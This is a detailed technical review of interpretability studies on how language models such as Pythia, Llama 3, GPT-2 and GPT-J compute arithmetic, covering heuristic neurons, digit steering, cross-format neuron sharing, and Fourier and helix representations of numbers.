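During training, the share of neurons that already had their final label rose gradually from one checkpoint to the next. Earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less. On average, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons at a checkpoint, measured by faithfulness.

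They then repeated the experiment on single sums at every checkpoint, with 50 solved sums per operator. Removing 5 or 10 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy substantially, and removing 25 reduced it to nearly zero throughout. Removing random heuristic neurons had much less effect. The subtraction tests cover only sums that Pythia can solve, which are one in 25 at the end of training and may not be typical.

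Switching off a neuron stops every computation that uses it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the argument Nikankin and colleagues make on their project page, that its results make another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". If a model added numbers by adding angles on circles, its neurons would respond at regular intervals, many of them would match modulo templates, and switching them off would also ruin its answers. The results do make it unlikely that Pythia has a separate mechanism that works without these neurons.

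*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare measurements, finds that a combination of heuristics best describes the models' behaviour. It adds that heuristic and exact computations may coexist in the same model.

Gradual development does not favour heuristics either, since we would expect it whether the neurons are better described as heuristics or as waves. A gradual rise might look like a sign that no general method is forming, because small models trained only on modular arithmetic can memorise their examples for a long time and then develop such a method abruptly. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked number features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 while a language model trained on ordinary text, and these also grew smoothly from the start.

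### Turning 136 into 137

Making a model get a sum wrong is easier than steering it to a chosen answer, since damage to many different parts of the model can cause an error. Du and colleagues wanted to make Llama 3 8B answer "120+16=" with 137 instead of 136. Doing this by silencing neurons for "ends in 6" and adjusting neurons for "ends in 7" would be much more specific evidence of what those neurons do than an arbitrary wrong answer.

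They used 10,000 additions with operands and results below 1,000. Their 320 neurons are about one in 700 of those in layers 16 to 31, but setting all of them to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. When 320 random neurons were set to zero instead, accuracy was 92.1%.

Instead of the five types, they used only the digits of the result: ten possible digits in each of three places. As the matching program had labelled just 66 of their neurons, they assigned neurons to digits with their linear classifier instead, training one version for each place:

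$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{a}\,W_1W_2$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of 320 activations and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ contains a score for each of the ten digits. The product $W_1W_2$ gives every neuron a weight for every digit. To find the neurons for "ends in 7", they ranked all 320 by the absolute value of their weight for 7 and took the top 50.

Membership in one of these groups means something different from a label in the catalogue. A neuron can rank high for 7 because its unusually low activation on sums ending in 7 helps distinguish them from other sums. The groups must also overlap, since there are ten groups of 50 but only 320 neurons.

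Zeroing the top neurons for a digit sharply reduced accuracy on sums with that digit and slightly reduced it on others. Du and colleagues attribute the side effects to superposition, where one neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

To steer an answer, they intervene in two steps. With $S_6$ and $S_7$ as the top 50 neurons for each digit, they first set

$$z_n = 0 \quad \text{for } n \in S_6$$

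and then

$$z_n = \bar{z}_n^{(7)} \quad \text{for } n \in S_7$$

where $\bar{z}_n^{(7)}$ is the neuron's average activation over all sums that end in 7. For example, they silence neuron 10778 in layer 30, which ranks second for 6, and shift neuron 10436 in layer 28 to its average for 7.

Averaged over all pairs of different digits, steering worked for 81.4% of sums in the ones place and 68.1% in the tens place. In the hundreds place it worked for only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons per digit. Success seems to require only that the answer has the target digit, so 147 and 137 might both count.

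The low figure for hundreds comes partly from sums whose hundreds digit is 0 or 1. Steering away from 0 worked in about 2% of cases and steering away from 1 in about 1%, compared with 48% for the other digits. The classifier may have had too few examples of these sums, because only about 1% of the valid additions have a sum below 100 and about 3% have a sum from 100 to 199.

The success rate in the ones place ranged from 99.9%, for turning 8 into 7, to 21.9%, for turning 9 into 4. Changing 6 into 7, as in the example, worked 98.5% of the time. The authors published five failures each for an easy pair (0 to 2, with 95.2% success) and a hard one (0 to 4, with 29.9%). In four of the five failures for the hard pair, the model still gave the correct answer, such as 910 for 560+350, apparently because the intervention was too weak to change the digit. In the fifth, it gave no answer.

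The method worked less well in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 70B, where the average in the ones place was 49.4% and 42.3%, respectively. It also worked less well for subtraction in Llama 3 8B, where Du and colleagues needed 640 neurons to start with and 150 per digit to reach 61.4%. The classifier's accuracy for subtraction stayed below 90%, and they suspect subtraction needs a different set of heuristics.

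Steering towards the correct digit also fixed 213 of the 388 additions in which the model got the ones digit wrong. This fits the idea that the right answer sometimes gets too little support. The method isn't a practical way to correct a model, though, because someone has to know the right digit first.

Reading a digit accurately from the activations didn't guarantee that steering would work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a column of an addition receives a carry, then pushed the model's state along the probe's direction in 73 problems. The model was no more likely to prefer the answer with the changed carry than when its state was pushed in matched control directions. That intervention changed one layer at one token, whereas Du and colleagues changed dozens of neurons that can be spread over 16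 layers.

### Which digits are easy to swap

If "ends in 4" and "ends in 9" were simply two of ten separate categories, there would be no obvious reason why some swaps should be harder than others. Du and colleagues noticed that steering in the ones place often fails when the two digits are 4 or 5 apart. The pattern is clearer with the digits arranged in a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. Averaging their published rates by the number of steps between the two digits gives:

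| Steps around the circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 96% | 93% | 78% | 68% | 62% |

Steering turned 9 into 0 in 99.4% of cases and 0 into 9 in 93.4%, even though 0 and 9 are the furthest apart of all the digits on a number line. This would be expected if the neurons' activations vary smoothly with a period of 10. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with the theory that models represent numbers on a helix, but leave it to future work.

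Success also depends on the target digit, which the circle doesn't explain. Steering towards 3 worked in 93.6% of cases and steering towards 4 in only 59.2%. In the tens place, swaps between two even digits or two odd digits succeeded in 77% of cases on average, against 61% for swaps between an even and an odd digit. So the groups for 20 and 40 seem to have something in common that the groups for 20 and 30 don't, which we wouldn't expect if the ten digit templates were independent.

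How well individual neurons separate the digits doesn't fully explain the steering either. Du and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the difference between a neuron's average activation for one digit and for the rest by the spread of its activations. Neurons that the classifier ranks high tend to separate the digits well. But steering with neurons chosen by this measure alone worked clearly less well than with the classifier's ranking, though much better than with random neurons. The classifier evaluates the neurons together, so it can use one whose activation is ambiguous by itself but informative alongside others.

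The experiments show that a neuron's group predicts which sums depend on it, but none of them compares the five types with another way of dividing the same neurons, so they don't show that these types are the right division. The two studies also use different rules to assign neurons to digits. Most of the 320 neurons failed the matching test for digits, yet groups drawn from them can change a chosen digit of the answer. Other divisions might pass the same tests, including one by digit position, since *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

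## Symbols, word problems and code: does a neuron keep its type?

If a neuron's type is a property of the network, it should stay the same when the same calculation is written in a different form. Naganna and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. They wrote each calculation in symbols ("226-68="), as Python code and as a short word problem. In every form, the answer was the next token.

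Accuracy depends heavily on the format. Llama 3 8B solves 75% of 2,520 multiplications whose product is a single token when they are written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems. The 1B model solves 21% in symbols, 73% in code and 48% as word problems. Both models can multiply many numbers in code that they can't multiply in symbols, either because code uses different neurons or because the same neurons behave differently.

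### Finding the neurons that three formats share

Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each operator and format, using 100 prompts that the model answers correctly. Patching every neuron in layers 16 to 31 would take about 229,000 runs per prompt, so they first made a shortlist with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

$$E \approx (z'_n - z_n)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_n}$$

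Here $z_n$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $z'_n$ is its activation on the second prompt, and $m$ is the patching score $E$ treated as a function of the activation. One gradient calculation estimates the effect for all the neurons, but the estimate is accurate only if the score is roughly linear in the activation. They kept the 2,000 neurons per layer with the highest estimates, actually patched each of those, and kept the top 200.

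They ranked neurons for the shortlist by the mean effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours inconsistent effects, although they say the ranking favours strong and consistent ones. This probably matters little, because the shortlist is ten times as long as the final list and the final ranking uses only the mean.

They then took the neurons that appear on all three lists. Llama 3 8B has 784 of these for addition and between 733 and 803 for each of the other operators. If each list has 200 neurons per layer, the shared neurons make up about a quarter of each list, whereas three random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average.

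The overlap is greatest when the lists contain about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it falls as they get longer. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a small core of neurons is used for every format and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one. Noise could also produce this decline, because lower-ranked neurons have small effects and their order may depend heavily on which 100 prompts were sampled. Comparing two lists made from different samples of symbolic prompts would show how much of the decline comes from noise rather than format.

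Other work explains why late neurons could serve several formats. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) found that, in word problems, attention moves the operator to the last position around layers 13 and 14 and the operands around layers 15 and 16. The MLPs start computing the answer at about layer 18. By then, the model has mostly finished interpreting the text.

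Overlap is much lower when the numbers themselves are written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares problems such as "44 + 22 =" with "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in 13 models, using the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most in each format. On the measure that Nikankin and colleagues used to compare operators, the overlap between digits and words was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, against about 0.005 for random lists of neurons. Models with more overlap in English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

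That correlation suggests a selection effect in the Llama 3 results. Naganna and colleagues chose neurons using only problems the model solves. De Varda and colleagues also included problems it gets wrong, and median accuracy in English was just 36%. The neurons may overlap most on problems the model solves in both formats.

At a coarser level, number words and digits look more alike. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) traced connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in five models. The circuits for calculations in digits and in number words were similar. The circuits for word problems fell between those for calculation and those for a task that only converts digits to words or back. The word problems were much harder, though, and Llama 3.1 8B solved only 11% of them.

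### Keeping only the shared neurons, or removing them

Naganna and colleagues ran two ablation tests to check whether the model uses the shared neurons to do arithmetic, since overlap alone doesn't show this. In the keep-only test, they left the shared neurons intact and set all the remaining MLP neurons from layer 16 onward to their average activations. In the knockout test, they set only the shared neurons to their averages.

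For addition and subtraction, keeping the shared neurons brought faithfulness close to the full model's once the lists reached 100 to 500 neurons per layer. The upper figure seems to conflict with the paper's statement that it uses the top 200 throughout. Faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. In the knockout test, faithfulness fell quickly when the shared neurons were removed, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

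Both tests left attention and the first 16 layers intact, so the results don't show how the operands reach the last position. Random neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons in these layers contribute nothing to arithmetic. A stronger control would be neurons that rank high in only one format. If removing those did as much damage in that format as removing the shared neurons, the shared neurons would be only part of the mechanism for that format.

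### Moving activations from a solved prompt to a failed one

Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that the model solves in one format and gets wrong in another. They ran the failed prompt again, but set the shared neurons to the activations they had at the last token of the solved prompt. They tested up to 600 such pairs for each operator and direction.

With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions in symbols, whether the activations came from code or from a word problem. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85%. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results from code were less stable and got worse as the lists grew. The authors suggest that longer lists include neurons with code-specific activations that interfere with the answer in symbols. If so, some neurons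 on all three lists behave differently in code. The authors also urge caution about the division results because division answers are much less varied.

Transferring the activations of an equal number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. A second control used the shared neurons but took their activations from a solved prompt with different operands. This mismatched control is more informative. If it also corrected many failures, the transfer might just be improving the model's calculation in general. If the model instead gave the other prompt's answer, that would show that the activations carry a specific result. The paper's discussion reports an outcome only for the random neurons.

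The authors conclude that failures come from different activation states in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The high recovery rates show that activations from code or a word problem work in a symbolic prompt, but not that the failure began in these neurons. If attention delivered the wrong operands in the failed prompt, the late neurons would produce a wrong answer even though they computed correctly, and overwriting their activations with those from a solved prompt would still correct the answer.

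Naganna and colleagues give some reason to suspect this step. They note that the narrow attention route identified by Mamidanna and colleagues fails on word problems and code, so attention probably works differently in those formats. To test whether the problem lies before or after the operands reach the last position, one could copy the whole state at that position just after they arrive and let the later neurons compute normally.

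### Measuring whether the labels agree

To test whether the shared neurons keep their types, Naganna and colleagues ran the classifier of Nikankin and colleagues on them separately in each format, with the same threshold of 0.6. They grouped the matching templates into families by the type of pattern and by whether it applies to one operand, both operands or the result. For example, "result between 150 and 180" belongs to the family "result range".

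They compared the families using Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a neuron belongs to these families:

- Symbols: result range, result modulo and result pattern
- Code: result range and result modulo
- Word problem: result range, result modulo and operand range

Symbols and code share two of three families, so their similarity is 0.67. Code and the word problem also score 0.67. Symbols and the word problem share two of four families, which gives 0.5. The pairwise average is 0.61. The three-way similarity is 0.5, because two of the four families appear in all three formats. The neuron doesn't count as an exact match, since the three sets are not identical.

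These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Operator | Identical families in all formats | Expected by chance | Pairwise similarity | Three-way similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Average | 30.6% | 2.7% | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The chance figures come from shuffling the labels among the neurons within each format. All the results are far above chance, but the similarity scores need more careful interpretation than the exact matches. Multiplication neurons still had a pairwise similarity of 0.57 in the shuffled data, because so many of them belong to the same families. The real value of 0.76 is only 44% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement.

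In its comparison with chance, the paper gives a pairwise similarity of 0.70 for addition instead of 0.83, and 0.49 for division instead of 0.67. The difference is largest for the operators with the most unlabelled neurons, so the lower figures probably count a missing label as a disagreement. The lower figures average 0.66 over the four operators, compared with 0.37 by chance.

Agreement is weaker in the smaller models. The average share of exact matches is 23% in the 3B model and 17% in the 1B model, where only 6% of division neurons have identical families in all three formats.

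Comparing families also hides changes within a family. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 600 to 700 in code would count as a perfect match, because both templates belong to "result range".

### Which labels change

For addition in Llama 3 8B, the classifier produced these counts for the 784 shared neurons:

| Family | Symbols | Word problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
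| Result pattern | 808 | 758 | 800 |
| Result modulo | 596 | 558 | 606 |
| Result range | 387 | 411 | 389 |
| Result value | 22 | 32 | 28 |
| Operand pattern | 222 | 292 | 226 |
| Operand range | 167 | 175 | 96 |
| Operand modulo | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Operand value | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both operands, range | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| Both operands, modulo | 22 | 40 | 34 |
| Identical operands | 0 | 4 | 6 |

One neuron can count several times, even within one family. The "value" families contain templates for a single number.

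The number of result labels varies much less across formats than the number of operand labels. The four result families total between 1,759 and 1,823 entries in each format, a difference of less than 4%. The operand families total 491 entries in symbols, 435 in code and 594 in word problems. Operand ranges fall from 167 entries in symbols to 96 in code.

The classifier may cause part of this difference. It matches operand templates against activations alone, which can change with the format, but it matches result templates against activations multiplied by the output vector's logits, and those logits are the same in every format. In the extreme case, a neuron with the same positive activation on every prompt would get its result labels entirely from its output vector, so the labels would be the same in every format. Classifying result templates from activations alone would remove this built-in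 agreement.

### Has the neuron changed, or only its label?

Naganna and colleagues take the similarity scores as evidence that shared neurons keep their functional roles. The scores do show that the labels are related between formats. However, about 70% of the shared neurons don't keep the same set of families, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a type is a property of the neuron itself.

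The labels could also shift while the neuron's causal role stays the same. Transferring activations worked equally well for addition and subtraction, correcting over 97% of failures, although addition neurons were more than twice as likely to keep identical families. This is weak evidence because there are only four operators, but it suggests that whether a transfer succeeds doesn't depend much on whether the labels match. That would make sense, because a transferred activation acts through the neuron's fixed output vector. The transfer experiment doesn't test when the neuron is active, which is what the labels are supposed to describe.

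Many of the changes may come from the threshold. An addition neuron with a score of 0.61 in symbols and 0.59 in code would lose the label "result between 240 and 270" because of a difference of about 160 out of the 7,936 prompts that fit the label, even if its activation map looked almost the same. Neurons with several labels have several chances to cross the threshold, and a single crossing can be enough to prevent an exact match.

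To separate these small shifts from real changes in behaviour, researchers could compare the activation maps directly. They would record each shared neuron's activation for the same operand pairs in all three formats and correlate the maps, without using templates or a threshold. As a baseline, they would also correlate maps from two wordings within one format, such as two versions of the same word problem. If a neuron loses a label but its maps correlate as strongly between formats as between wordings, its score has crossed the threshold without a real change in behaviour. A clearly lower correlation between formats would mean that the neuron responds to different numbers when the format changes.

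Correlation doesn't measure overall activation strength, so researchers would have to compare that separately. A neuron that activates half as strongly in word problems as in symbolic ones could keep all its labels but promote the answer only half as much, which might be enough to cause an error.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, made a simpler comparison of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted the activations of 28 neurons for ordinary additions and for questions such as "Which month comes six months after August?" The patterns were similar, even though the additions had numbers as answers and the questions had months.

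## GPT-J: numbers on a helix and neurons as sums of waves

When Du and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B from one final digit to another, the easiest swaps were between neighbours on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The five neuron types don't explain this, but a rival description does. It places numbers on circles and treats a neuron's activation as a sum of waves. The fullest version of this description is for GPT-J, though the idea comes from much smaller models that can only do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

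### Adding angles

In modular addition, counting restarts from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock has modulus 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and it learned to solve almost all the others. By their account, it works in three steps:

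1. The embedding (the vector that the model looks up for each token) represents a number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This is a position on a circle. The model uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the positions of the two numbers. With $\theta=w_k a$ and $\varphi=w_k b$ for the two angles, they use the standard identities
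$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi)=\sin\theta\cos\varphi+\cos\theta\sin\varphi$$
3. The output weights give every candidate answer $c$ a logit close to
$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$
where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle.

Every cosine in the last formula reaches its maximum at the correct answer. With a single circle at $k=1$, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so they would be hard to tell apart. With five circles, the cosines differ at wrong answers and tend to cancel. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about -2.

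For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those activations with the formula, the model's loss (the error that training minimises) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing all but the five frequencies from the output reduced the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it considerably.

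The model's training history is also relevant to interpreting gradual development in Pythia. The model's accuracy on unseen sums jumped suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the training data, an effect known as grokking, but the circles and the computation on them had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. So even in the standard example of a sudden transition, the general method formed gradually.

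### The Pizza algorithm

A model can place numbers on a circle without adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name Clock algorithm to the method above and found a model that uses a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles.

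The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and normal attention makes this possible. The model with constant attention averages the two vectors instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4, while the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area around it looks like two opposite slices of pizza, so a model can find the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

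This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logits reflect the problem:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$
$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks to zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle. In the constant-attention model, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, against 75% for the Clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of sums, but three together gave it for 91.4%, because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. When the researchers varied the model's width and attention strength, it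 switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some models ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side.

In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) play down the difference. They trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers and found the same kind of neuron in all of them, one whose response is a wave of a single frequency, cut off below zero. If the modulus is 66 and the wave has a period of 6, the neuron responds fully to multiples of 6, half as strongly to the numbers next to them, and not at all to the rest. Numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 therefore always get the same response. With a modulus of 67, no such period fits exactly, and the neuron responds to a set of numbers near the wave's peak, more weakly the further they are from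 it. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows down the answer to one of these sets, and a few frequencies together are enough to identify the answer. They liken this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 uniquely determine a number below 91.

In these small models, "modulo neuron" and "wave" can therefore describe the same neuron. Labeling neurons by remainder would be correct for the neuron in the first network but only approximately correct for the one in the second, although both follow the same rule.

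### Periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2

Ordinary addition never wraps around to zero, so it isn't obvious that a language model would use circles for it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for them in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.74% of new ones.

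Zhou and colleagues analysed the number embeddings with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The same periods appeared in the logits that individual layers contribute. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 promotes all even numbers, which is a wave of period 2. Other components contribute long waves that favour numbers near 108. They call the first effect classification and the second approximation. Between layers 20 and 30 the model's provisional answer is usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the approximation seems to come first.

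The researchers filtered these waves out of the layers' outputs to test whether the model needs them. The table gives the share of sums the model still solved.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods longer than about 10 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the two roles. With long waves removed from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. With short waves removed from attention, they were off by less than 6.

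Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly classifies. The last column of the table suggests this division is too neat. Removing short waves lowers the score by 21 points when done in attention and 2 points when done in the MLPs, but by 73 points when done in both, so each must be able to make up for much of what the other loses. The division also doesn't carry over to Llama 3 8B, where Yan could switch off attention from layer 18 onward without harming three-digit addition, so any work on the last digit from that layer on must happen in the MLPs.

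The periods come from pre-training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on additions alone, it developed no such waves. Its accuracy reached 94.4%, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch but 100% in all five runs when it started with number embeddings from a pre-trained model. *Convergent Evolution* suggests why additions alone weren't enough. When every number is a single token, the sums never wrap around to zero, and models trained from scratch develop different periods, or none, from run to run. When longer numbers are split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 appear reliably.

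Most of this evidence comes from a model that Zhou and colleagues had trained specially for addition. They found similar waves in GPT-J and another open model, Phi-2, with no extra training and four worked examples in the prompt. When GPT-J made an error, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, compared with 73% for Phi-2. These errors suggest that the models use waves to add, but a mechanism without waves would make the same kind of error if it handled the last digit separately.

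### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, built on these findings to give a full account of how a general language model adds. They tested three models, without extra training, on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose MLPs lack the gate that makes Llama's neurons harder to analyze.

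After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for different numbers vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also vary along one direction in which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. At 100 the line breaks off, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the results for smaller numbers may not extend to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the line and the circles in one formula for the model's state at a number $a$:

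$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$
$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. For $a=63$, the list $B(a)$ is

$$[63,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ -0.59,\ -0.31,\ 0.95,\ -0.68,\ -0.73]$$

The first entry is the size of the number. The next two show that it is odd. The pair for period 5 gives its remainder of 3 when divided by 5, the pair for period 10 gives its last digit, and the final pair gives its position on a circle that repeats every 100. The matrix $C$ turns these nine values into a vector with as many entries as the model's state.

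With only one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which rises along a line as it goes round. With four, the curve goes round four circles at different speeds while moving along the same line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix. They included the period of 100 partly because it is strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so they didn't choose the periods from the data alone.

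To find $C$, they reduced the states at each layer to their 100 principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. They then used linear regression to predict the reduced states from the nine values and converted the result back to the full space.

They used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone wouldn't show that. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state at that number with the helix's version of $a$, and measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, $a+b$. For comparison, they patched in the real state, the first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial of degree nine. They repeated this for five other tasks. The table gives the average rise at the layer where each method did best.

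| Task | Real state | Helix | Principal components | Circles | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

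For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real state, compared with 73% for the principal components with the same number of parameters. The nine principal components capture as much of the variation between states as any nine directions can, so the helix must capture more of the variation that matters for adding. Leaving out the line reduces the recovered effect only slightly, so most of the benefit comes from the circles.

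Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this result in several ways. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answers, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. They also fitted the circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3, and those numbers still fell roughly in the right places on it; 93, for example, fell between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

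Among the other tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation is the most telling of these because the model only has to copy $a$ to answer it, yet the helix still loses about a third of the effect. The state must therefore contain something about the number that the nine values leave out. In division, a polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the answer depends mostly on the size of $a$. Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue covers all four operators, whereas the evidence for the helix is strong only for addition and for subtracting a constant.

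GPT-J's number vectors lie almost on a line, but adding positions on that line is inaccurate, which may explain why the model uses circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the vectors ($R^2=0.997$), added the positions of two numbers and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time. A small error in position can turn 63 into 64 on a line of a hundred numbers, but it rarely turns an odd number into an even one on a circle with only two positions.

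### From two helices to the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, in four stages:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and promote the answer tokens.

The sum 36 + 27 can be found by adding angles on two circles, with periods of 10 and 100. On the circle of ten, the last digits 6 and 7 are at 216° and 252°. These add up to 468°, or 108° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 3. On the circle of a hundred, 36 is at 129.6° and 27 is at 97.2°. These add up to 226.8°, the position of 63.

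The main evidence is that a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ can replace the state at the last token. At some layers, it does so better than 27 principal components. Attention has a smaller role. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of the twenty carry the operands' helices, five write the sum's helix to the output late in the model, and four do some of both.

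The boundary at layer 19 comes from two measurements on each MLP: how much of the MLP's effect remains when the a+b helix replaces its output, and how much of the effect reaches the logits directly instead of passing through later layers. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix fits the output increasingly well, and most of the effect is indirect. From MLP 19 onward, the fit is worse and more of the effect is direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14–18 build the helix and the later MLPs translate it into tokens.

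Nikankin and colleagues found a similar order in Llama 3 8B, where neurons that respond to one operand also tend to come before those that respond to the result. The two accounts agree on where the steps in the computation happen but describe them differently.

### Neurons as sums of waves

For individual neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the preactivation, the value $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_n$ that the neuron computes from the incoming state before the nonlinear function $\sigma$. They first ranked GPT-J's neurons by attribution patching. The top 4,587, about 1% of the total, were enough for the model to complete 80% of the test sums with all other neurons fixed at their averages. For each of these neurons they fitted the formula

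$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_n\approx\sum_{t}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

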